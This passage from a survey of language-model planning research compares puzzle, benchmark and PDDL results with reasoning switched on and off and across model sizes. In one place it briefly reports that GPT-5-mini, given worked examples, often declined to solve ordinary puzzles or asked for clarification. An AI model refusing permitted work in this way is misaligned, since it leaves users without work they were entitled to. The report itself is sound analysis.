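| Model | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Search-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | about 8% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 2% to 6% | 2% to 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-Thinking, the strongest model, gained a lot, and none of the others gained anything. This looks like the 2022 pattern again, but 50 puzzles are too few to show much. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 4 puzzles with the zero-shot prompt and 15 with the search-style prompt, a gap that would arise by chance roughly once in a hundred comparisons. Its gain from 4 to 11 with chain-of-thought prompting is borderline significant, and the difference between 11 and 15 is too small to be meaningful by itself.

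GPT-5-mini went from four solved puzzles to between one and three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one fewer. Chance could easily explain both changes. Llama solved none of 50, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. That is higher than the same model achieved with any ordinary chain-of-thought prompt in Sel and colleagues' planning tests. The test would not have detected a prompt that doubled Llama's success rate from 1% to 2%.

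GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have built-in reasoning, so none of the three prompts made them answer without reasoning. The zero-shot prompt amounts to direct prompting only for Llama. The GPT-5-Thinking result shows that worked examples can help a model that already reasons, which is unexpected given the o1 results. It doesn't measure how much reasoning helps compared with none.

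The ways of failing differed more clearly than the success rates:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly proposed moves that the board did not allow, with all three prompts.
- Llama 3.1 8B did the same, except that with chain-of-thought prompting many of its replies contained no list of moves at all.
- GPT-5-mini, when it had worked examples, much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.

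Llama's missing lists and GPT-5-mini's refusals count as failures, but in these cases the models gave no plan. The prompt may have left their ability to plan unchanged.

#### What the examples taught

The search-style examples show less searching than their name suggests. The three puzzles take three, five and six moves to solve, and every move brings a tile one place closer to its goal. Most random boards cannot be solved this way, because some tiles have to move away from their goals to let others pass. One example includes the option to return to an earlier position, but the solver never needs it.

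The examples also contain mistakes. One lists tile 6 as a possible move when it is not next to the gap, and another line gives the wrong distance for a move. GPT-5-Thinking still did best with this prompt. Together with the random searches on the Game of 24, this suggests that a strong model does not need flawless examples as long as they show it a workable approach. A model that makes illegal moves as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did here needs a different kind of help.

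#### Retries and a list of legal moves

When a model failed, Schepanowski and Ling let it continue from the last legal position for up to three more attempts. In one version they presented that position as a new puzzle. In another they named the mistake, and in a third they also gave the length of the shortest solution.

GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles with the search-style prompt and the most informative feedback. On average, each solved puzzle took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and the solution had 49 moves when 21 would have been enough. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most 18%, when they simply tried again from where they had left off. Llama 3.1 8B still solved none. Retrying helps a model that can get part of the way, because each attempt shortens the remaining problem, but by this measure the 8B model could not make that partial progress.

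With the chain-of-thought prompt, both GPT-5 models did worse as the feedback became more detailed. The researchers don't explain this, and with only 50 puzzles, some of the trend may be noise.

In a last experiment, a program kept track of the board and, at each turn, showed the model the current position, the legal moves and the previous move. The model had to answer with one number. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually avoided that, but wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

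Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are poor planners even when they don't have to track the state. GPT-5-Thinking's results make that conclusion doubtful, since it solved 15 of the same puzzles when it could write down a whole solution. In the turn-by-turn version, each call started afresh and the reply had to be a bare number, so the models couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. For the strongest model, this hurt more than not having to track the board helped.

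## Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

The 8-puzzle study could not show how much GPT-5-Thinking's reasoning contributed, because the model reasoned with every prompt. If a model's built-in reasoning can be switched off, researchers can give it the same problems in both modes. Both runs use the same parameters, so differences in model size or training data cannot explain a gap in scores. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show directly whether small models gain less.

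### What the switch changes

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the switch works in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With reasoning off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning passage, and the model continues from there. The developers fine-tuned the two flagship models, Qwen3 32B and 235B, on examples with and without reasoning, then trained the smaller models to imitate the flagships in both modes. The scores with reasoning off therefore come from models trained to answer directly.

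Switching reasoning on also changes the token budget, since a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", isolates the amount of reasoning by cutting Qwen3's reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens, between 64 and 2,048, and appending the phrase with which the model normally stops. Those runs differ only in how much the model reasoned, whereas flipping the switch also changes the text that the model receives. None of the planning studies below caps the reasoning like this, and some make other changes to the prompt.

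### Eleven small models on ACPBench Hard

The broadest test of small models is in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, who ran eleven open-weight models on the 1,040 questions of ACPBench Hard. The models were Qwen3.5 at five sizes from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8 27B, three Gemma 4 models and two Granite 3.3 models. In the direct condition, reasoning was off and the worked examples showed only answers. In the reasoning condition, reasoning was on and the examples included it. A third condition placed the model in an agent program that let it keep notes in files while it searched.

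The direct and reasoning conditions differ in more than reasoning. The researchers used each developer's recommended sampling settings, so the larger Qwen3.5 models ran at a temperature of 0.7 without reasoning and 1.0 with it. Only in the reasoning condition did they follow the model's reply with a short request for its final answer, which could prevent some formatting errors. The results therefore measure the combined effect of these changes, of which reasoning is probably the largest. Each model answered each question only once per condition.

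#### A model with two abilities

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether planning questions all draw on one ability. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats each model in each condition as a student taking an exam. In the simplest version, student $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, question $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is

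$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The version that the researchers preferred has two abilities and two difficulties, and it multiplies the chances:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}).$$

Because the two chances are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a student's ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 on one dimension and falls short by 2 on the other. The chances are 88% and 12%, and their product is about 10%. Raising the stronger ability by another 2 points raises the product only to 12%. If the abilities were added instead, the same improvement would raise the student's chance from 50% to 88%.

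The two-ability product model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both a single-ability model and a model that adds two abilities. Including a third or fourth ability raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and standard statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured two. Because the two-ability model is only slightly more accurate than the single-ability model, the case for two abilities rests more on how differently they respond to reasoning.

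The researchers call one ability operational reasoning and the other structural enumeration. Operational reasoning matters most for listing the actions that are possible now, predicting the state after an action and finding the faulty step in a plan. Structural enumeration matters most for identifying which facts can ever become true, which actions can ever become possible, and which facts are landmarks, meaning they must hold at some point in every valid plan. In the three-block instance, "the hand holds C" is a landmark because every plan has to take C off A.

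They then estimated how each ability changes with reasoning and with model size:

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning condition instead of direct | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent program with notes instead of direct | +1.97 | −1.19 |
| One unit of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |

A gain of 1.81 multiplies the odds by about six, so reasoning would raise a 50% chance of getting the operational part of a question right to 86%. A change of −0.39 would lower a 50% chance to 40%. The paper gives no margins of error, so the small negative figure is better read as no gain than as evidence of harm.

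Dividing 1.81 by 4.34 converts the effect of reasoning into an equivalent increase in model size. Turning reasoning on raised operational reasoning by as much as making the model 1.5 times as large would if the logarithm is natural, or 2.6 times as large if it is base 10 (the paper does not specify the base). That is a modest effect for a method that can use tens of thousands of tokens per question.

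#### Whether the gain depends on size

The regression has no term for reasoning combined with size, so it adds the same 1.81 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters as for one with 27 billion and cannot show whether larger models gain more. The charts of individual models show that turning reasoning on in Granite 3.3 raised scores for operational reasoning and lowered them for structural enumeration at both 2 and 8 billion parameters, so at least one model with only 2 billion parameters got some benefit.

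The paper reports overall accuracy with and without reasoning for a single model, Qwen3.5 27B, which answered 47.8% of 800 questions correctly without reasoning and 62.0% with it. In an earlier run with a different set-up for the notes, it scored 46.8% and 63.0%, so the gain of about 15 points looks stable. With the agent program, the same model reached only 53.6%, even though reasoning was still on and it could write its search into files. Seven of the eight models on which the agent program worked did no better with it than with plain reasoning.

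Accuracy varied widely around the average. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B found the faulty step in a plan 93% of the time, but named an action that can never become possible only 7% of the time. In a transcript of the second kind of question from the agent program, the correct answer was to unload a package from an airplane at a place without an airport. The model instead named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. It had assumed that only the airplane's starting place was an airport, although the problem listed the others. It also wrote a reminder to check for more airports but never did.

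Structural enumeration scores may be flat partly because nearly every model fails some of the questions in every condition. Qwen3.5 27B gained more from a complete list of reachable facts in the prompt than from its own reasoning, which is a clearer sign that reasoning alone is not enough.

#### Prompts that name the missing skill

Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the models to think about landmarks, reachability and the path as a whole. On structural questions, it worked better than the general reasoning prompt for most of the Qwen models and worse for all three Gemma 4 models. It raised Granite 3.3 2B's accuracy by 7.2 points and lowered Granite 3.3 8B's by 2.3. Telling a model which kind of reasoning to do had no reliable effect, even among models that already reason. Similarly, a prompt with hand-written chains of thought that suited one model often did little for another.

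#### Open answers and ready-made ones

The earlier ACPBench has yes/no and four-option questions about the same skills, so Huang and colleagues could compare the formats:

| Task | Open answer | Four options | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty step in a plan | 46% | 49% | 71% |
| Predict the state after an action | 46% | 83% | 85% |
| Decide which facts can become true | 29% | 72% | 75% |
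| Name a landmark | 25% | 77% | 77% |
| List all actions possible now | 16% | 79% | 82% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 3% | 66% | 63% |

The gap between yes/no and open questions grows almost steadily with a task's difficulty in structural enumeration. The researchers attribute the gap to open questions requiring the model to find the answer, whereas yes/no questions only require it to check one. Guessing explains part of the gap, because it yields 50% on yes/no questions. The 63% score on whether an action can ever become possible is what a model would get if it knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest, but a quarter is still far more than the 3% scored on the open version.

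Strict marking probably explains another part. A model asked to list all possible actions is marked wrong if it omits one, while a yes/no question requires it to judge only one action.

The open format is the relevant one for planning, because real planning tasks don't come with four plans to choose from. On ACPBench, small and large models gained from chain-of-thought prompting in opposite patterns depending on the question format, but those results come from the two formats that overstate planning ability most.

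### Whole plans at one size, with and without reasoning

ACPBench Hard tests parts of planning, while *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested complete answers on 1,000 problems written in Bangla, such as arranging clinic appointments, assigning exam rooms or choosing a route within a budget. In 256 of them, no plan meets all the conditions, and the correct answer is that none exists. Each of the other 744 has exactly one correct answer, because the prompt specifies what to optimise and how to break ties.

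The comparison is cleaner than the one on ACPBench Hard. The model received the same prompt in both modes, with no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step, and the temperature was 0 throughout. The researchers ran Qwen3.5 at four sizes without reasoning and switched reasoning on only for the largest:

| Model | All problems correct | Correct plan, where one exists | Wrongly says no plan exists | Correctly says no plan exists |
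|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.1% | 8.3% | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19.6% | 12.8% | 21.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.9% | 19.5% | 41.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning on | 80.3% | 76.9% | 2.0% | 90.2% |

Switching reasoning on in the 27B model raised the overall score by 49.4 points, compared with a 27.6-point gain from increasing model size from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

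The overall score understates the difference, because a program that always answers "no plan exists" would get 25.6%. The 27B model gave that answer on almost half of all problems, and more than half of its 30.9% came from problems where the answer was right. Counting only plans, the increase in size added 15 points and reasoning added 57. By this measure, one small open-weight model gained more from reasoning than any small model in the planning experiments of 2022 to 2025 gained from a chain-of-thought prompt.

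This effect is much larger than on ACPBench Hard, where reasoning helped about as much as using a model 1.5 to 2.5 times the size, and the same 27B model gained about 14 points. The gap may arise because the Bangla problems state every condition explicitly and mostly require arithmetic, comparison and careful checking, which resemble operational reasoning. Few require proving that no sequence of actions can lead to some outcome. Those that ask whether a plan exists are made by changing one number or rule until no plan works, so a model can often find the conflict by working through the conditions.

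#### Easy and hard problems

Masud and colleagues rated each problem by the number of conditions and facts needed to solve it, from 10 or fewer for easy problems to more than 20 for hard ones. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B found the correct plan for 37.2% of the easy solvable problems and 7.4% of the hard ones. With reasoning, it found 91.6% and 59.6%, a gain of a little over 50 percentage points in both groups.

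These gains are equal, but the simple error model suggests that reasoning was somewhat less effective where there was more to keep track of. If errors are independent, a success rate of $s$ corresponds to an average of $-\ln(s)$ errors per plan. Reasoning reduced this average from about 1.0 to 0.09 on easy problems, or elevenfold, and from 2.6 to 0.5 on hard problems, or fivefold. However, this calculation treats a schedule or a purchase as if it were a chain of steps.

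The gain also varied by type of answer. On tasks that involved selecting items under a set of conditions, such as choosing suppliers within a budget, reasoning raised the score from 10.0% to 84.5%. On schedules, it raised the score from 28.6% to 68.6%, the lowest score with reasoning for any type of answer. A schedule has many interdependent start times, so one wrong time can make the others wrong.

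#### What the benchmark leaves open

The smaller Qwen3.5 models were not tested with reasoning, so the table cannot show whether a 2B or 9B model would have gained as much. It shows that reasoning can help more than a thirteenfold increase in size at the top of the range, where the model is already good enough to use it. There is also no evidence here of how frontier models change when reasoning is off, because the two tested had it on. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 98.7%.

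Exact matching might mark a valid plan as wrong because it breaks a tie differently, but this hardly matters for the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B. In a check of 50 of its wrong plans, 49 broke a stated condition. Some plans copied the date from the example of the answer format. Translating the problems into English raised the share of correct plans from the three smaller Qwen models by at most 2.4 points, so language is not the main obstacle.

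The one drawback of reasoning was that 5.8% of the 27B model's answers were missing or in the wrong format, perhaps because some reasoning ran on too long. Without reasoning, the model always answered in the required format.

### The same switch at three sizes

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, ran Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters with and without reasoning on 30 tasks. In each task, the model calls simple tools to search a small database, check conditions and submit a decision. The tasks form six levels, from following an instruction to keeping track of several conditions over 8 to 12 tool calls.

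The switch made a clear difference on only one level, where the model has to pass the result of one tool to another:

| Model | Pass rate with reasoning | Effect of reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | +9 points | +2 to +16 |
| Qwen3 14B | 84% | +12 points | +6 to +18 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | −12 points | −18 to −6 |

The small models did better with reasoning on, and the 32B model did worse, the reverse of the 2022 pattern. Karmakar and Chatterjee infer from the transcripts that the smaller models need the reasoning to combine the two calls. They think the 32B model can already work out what to do without it, and that its reasoning uses up output it needs to finish the task. With reasoning on, the 32B model also took about 90 seconds per passed task, more than twice as long as GPT-5.

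The evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest, because each level has only five tasks, which the researchers repeated with different wordings and runs. The intervals cover variation between repeats, not variation between tasks, so five other tasks could show a different pattern. The 32B model also acquired its two modes differently from the other two models, so differences between sizes could partly come from training.

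Passing one tool's result to another requires little planning. On the level that requires more, where conditions persist over many calls, reasoning made almost no difference at any model size. Pass rates were 0% for the 8B and 32B models, 4% for the 14B model, and 10% for GPT-5. With rates this close to zero, the test could hardly have detected a gain from reasoning.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tested five sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning on and off, on following instructions about how to write a reply. At most sizes, reasoning improved or did not reduce compliance with requirements that involve counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and it reduced compliance with requirements for precision in small details. The researchers call the first group "planning". But they sorted the requirements partly by whether reasoning had helped with them,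 so the gain for that group is partly a result of the sorting. None of the replies contains a plan in the sense of a sequence of actions.

### Frontier models on puzzles of rising difficulty

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known comparison of models with and without reasoning. It used two pairs of models at or near the frontier in early 2025. One pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, is the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The other pair, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, shares a base model but had different later training, so the difference between them reflects everything that training changed, not only reasoning.

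The four puzzles let the researchers raise the difficulty in small steps:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
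- In their Blocksworld, the blocks have only three places to stand, so the method of putting every block on the table is not available.

They drew 25 replies from each model at each difficulty, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

#### Three ranges

A reasoning model uses far more tokens per reply, so comparing one reply with one reply would favour it. To make the comparison fairer, Shojaee and colleagues also gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counted a problem as solved if any reply was right. The model without reasoning could then make many short attempts. Averaged over the puzzles, the results fell into three ranges. For the Tower of Hanoi, the boundaries lie roughly here:

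| Range | Tower of Hanoi | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 4 disks, at most 15 moves | Models without reasoning did as well or better, with fewer tokens |
| Medium | 5 to 7 disks, 31 to 127 moves | Reasoning models had a growing advantage |
| Hard | 8 or more disks, at least 255 moves | Both kinds of model fell to about zero |

Claude's written reasoning showed why. On easy puzzles, it often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one late. On hard puzzles, it never found one and often kept an early mistake. Past the point where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left.

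The collapse is steeper than the simple error model predicts. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, which suggests an error rate of roughly 2% per move. At that rate, about half of the attempts at the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, would fail, yet Claude solved nearly all of them. The error rate per move must therefore rise with puzzle size.

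Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the models lacked a method by putting an algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping. The collapse came at about the same point. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models failed to carry out the steps, because the algorithm determines every move. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping only describes trying each legal move and backing out of dead ends, so the model still has to do the whole search.

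#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The paper's claim that reasoning models face a fundamental limit drew quick replies. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three objections to the experiments. First, at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, and a model may stop long before that. In one transcript, the model said it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Second, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the original study counted a model as wrong on these puzzles whatever it answered. Third, the Blocksworld prompt required the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one.

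Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He says he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The program is a textbook exercise that the models have surely seen many times. Writing it shows that they know the method, but it doesn't require the state tracking that a long list of moves does.

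In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that the collapse did not depend on these puzzles. The models made their first wrong move long before they reached their token limit, and they already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at temperature 0, so random word choices were not the cause. With normal sampling, it still solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles.

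Later experiments support parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the current position. This removed the limit on output, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks on and often moved back and forth endlessly. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the models had up to 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and never reached the limit. Output length therefore does not explain most of the failures at eight to ten disks.

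On River Crossing, the critics were right about much more than a few bad test cases. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, and it reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. An easy method solves this case in 197 crossings, with one pair staying in the boat and ferrying the others across. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

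The replies concern the hard puzzles and provide little evidence about the gain from reasoning, since Lawsen and the later experiments did not compare performance with and without it. Nobody in this exchange disputed the result for medium puzzles, some of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve only with reasoning. The finding for easy puzzles also stands, and it is consistent with AgentFloor, where Qwen3 32B did better without reasoning on a task it could already do.

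#### Travel and shopping

Newer models show the same advantage on more practical tasks. *DeepPlanning* (2026) had models plan trips and shopping under many conditions, using tools to look up prices, times and connections themselves. Models with built-in reasoning consistently outperformed their counterparts without it, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models at the highest reasoning effort scored best overall. GPT-5.2, which had the best score on travel, made about 224 tool calls per task. Models that made more calls generally did better, so reasoning may have helped partly by making the models look up more before committing to a plan.

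## Frontier models with reasoning built in

Few studies switch reasoning off in a frontier model. Most benchmarks run each model once in its default mode, so readers can estimate what reasoning adds only by comparing a model that reasons with an older one that doesn't. These models also differ in training data, probably in size, and in details that their makers don't publish. Such differences matter even between models that both reason. On the same 360 planning problems, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Comparing model generations therefore gives only a rough idea of how much reasoning contributes.

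### o1 on PlanBench

OpenAI's first models with built-in reasoning, o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, ran them on the 600 small Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had mostly failed a year earlier. They used the ordinary version, the obfuscated version with misleading names, and a new version in which every name is a random string. These are the results with no solved example in the prompt:

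| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.8% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The researchers' best guess was that OpenAI had built o1 from a version of GPT-4o. If so, training the model to reason added 62 percentage points on the ordinary problems and 53 on those with misleading names. In 2023, a state-tracking prompt had added fewer than 5 points to GPT-4's score on problems with the same misleading names. But OpenAI disclosed too little about o1 for anyone to separate the effect of written reasoning from other changes in training.

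Adding a solved example to the prompt lowered o1-preview's score on 600 problems with misleading names from 52.8% to 41.6%, a drop too large to be chance. On ACPBench, o1-mini had also done slightly worse with worked examples. OpenAI advised users to keep prompts for o1 short and direct.

#### Longer plans

Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote 110 larger Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 actions. o1-preview solved 26 of them, mostly those that need fewer than 28 actions, and o1-mini solved one.

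This fall is much steeper than the simple error model predicts. If the plans in the first set average eight actions, a success rate of 97.8% implies an error rate of about 0.3% per action. At that rate, o1-preview would still solve roughly 90% of the problems that need 40 actions. Its error rate per action must have risen with the number of blocks, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did with the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

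However, when an outside checker rejected o1-preview's plans and the model tried again, it solved 98.2% of the 110 problems within seven rounds. Seven independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, would solve about 85% if all the problems were equally hard, and fewer if they were not. So the feedback probably helped beyond giving the model more attempts.

o1-preview did worse still on Sokoban, where theory gives the strongest reason to look ahead. On 55 small puzzles, o1-preview solved seven, o1-mini six, and Llama 3.1 405B none. With the outside checker, o1-preview reached 24. Reasoning took the models from nothing to something, but o1-preview still failed most puzzles even with feedback.

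#### Problems without a solution

A good planner should also recognise when no plan exists. The researchers took 100 of the small Blocksworld problems and added an "x on y" condition to each goal, which made the goal impossible to satisfy. o1-preview correctly identified 27 as impossible. For 19 it returned an empty plan with no explanation, and for 54 it wrote a full plan that could not work. In one answer it treated A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C.

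When random strings replaced the names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models almost never called a problem impossible, whether or not it was.

#### What the gain cost

Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o and $1.80 for GPT-4. It took an average of 40 seconds on problems with ordinary names, 83 seconds with misleading names and 111 seconds with random strings. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, in 0.12 seconds each, on a personal computer.

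### Competition problems

PlanBench was too easy to show how much the next generation of models had improved, but the 360 competition-level problems in the 2026 version of Corrêa and colleagues' study were hard enough. Each model got the PDDL files, a solved problem from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The study used direct prompting, with an instruction to provide only the plan, so any reasoning came from the models' training. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

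The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Two of them, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Renaming doesn't affect classical planners, so each one has the same score in both columns.

| Model or planner | Original names, solved of 360 | Random names, solved of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
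| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, solved 20 problems, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause of the difference is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. The versions they ran date from April and August 2025, and the short interval makes this explanation more plausible because other kinds of progress had little time to add up. But GPT-5 is a different model, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

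Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over the best classical planner could be chance, since it had only one attempt per problem. Results also varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems in Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies, while no classical planner solved more than 31. In Rovers, where several planetary vehicles have to collect samples and send back data, it solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. It also lost in Sokoban, 15 to 22. The models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats many times.

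#### Open weights and small size

DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 problems with the original names, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly eight times as many as GPT-4.1. An open-weight model can evidently plan well. But DeepSeek-R1 is a large model, so its result doesn't show what a model of 8 or 27 billion parameters can do.

Obfuscation hurt DeepSeek-R1 more than any other reasoning model. It solved 41% fewer problems when they were obfuscated, compared with 26% fewer for GPT-5 and 6% fewer for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number of problems DeepSeek-R1 solved fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld and from 10 to 0 in Sokoban.

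#### Recognising a disguised domain

A model might solve an obfuscated problem by recognizing the familiar domain behind the random names. Corrêa and colleagues examined Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which Google lets users see, and found that the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never identified the other four domains.

Renaming lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's total by seven problems both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). If its success came mainly from recognition, the drop should have been larger in the unrecognised domains. It solved more Transport problems with random names than with the original ones (34 against 30), which gives an idea of how much a single attempt can vary.

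Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on problems obfuscated with random names, much as o1-preview had needed more time. The extra reasoning made up for most of the help that meaningful names would have given, but it made up for much less in the older models.

#### Methods and long plans

In its reasoning on Blocksworld problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often started by putting every block on the table, without being told to. In 2024, GPT-4 improved substantially on tall towers only when Stechly and colleagues put this method, or a narrower one, in the prompt. A model that already uses such a method has much less to gain from a chain-of-thought prompt.

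GPT-5 and the other models found several valid plans of more than 200 actions, including a 1,729-action plan by GPT-5 for an elevator problem. Under the simple error model, a planner with an even chance of completing a plan of that length makes about one mistake in 2,500 actions. Elevator plans repeat the same few actions, so this is weak evidence of GPT-5's error rate in Sokoban.

Classical planners still need far less computing power. They run on one processor core and typically take seconds on the problems they solve, while the language models need clusters of graphics cards. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and they consider classical planners decisively better at finding the shortest ones.

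When a language model beats a classical planner by a wide margin, the result depends on the choice of problems and the time limit. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 13. GPT-5.2 also solved all 48 problems in Grippers, a domain about carrying objects, where Fast Downward solved 7. The researchers chose problems to strain classical planners and stopped each run after 300 seconds.

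### Near-perfect scores and puzzling failures

On PlanBench's smaller problems, some recent models have little left to gain. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, first published in December 2025 and later updated, gives these success rates for two models without tools:

| PlanBench problems | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Depots (trucks and stacking combined) | 99.2% | 21.3% |
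| Logistics | 96.8% | 49.3% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 97.0% | 33.3% |
| Logistics, obfuscated | 97.5% | 7.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter, cheaper model in its family, solved nearly all the problems. Two years earlier, no model without built-in reasoning had reached 5% on the problems with misleading names.

GPT-5.4's scores are hard to interpret because the older and smaller GPT-5-mini did better, averaging 76.6% on the same four sets. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning off, which makes it fail most of the mazes it otherwise solves. The grading was also somewhat noisy. A language model compared each plan with a reference answer, whereas most planning studies use VAL. When the language model graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rates differed by about 7 percentage points on average.

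The same uncertainty affects *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), where Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% of the 600 Blocksworld problems with misleading names and GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%. That would put GPT-5.2 far below o1-preview, a model more than a year older, even though these problems were small and GPT-5 could solve some competition-size problems of the same kind. A score this low from a model with built-in reasoning is grounds to question whether it reasoned at all.

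GPT-5.4 also scored only 5.3% on the trip-planning task of NATURAL PLAN, against 98.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, though it did well on the benchmark's other two tasks. The way the benchmark counts travel days partly explains the low score. The researchers inspected the errors and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a travel day only for the city of departure.

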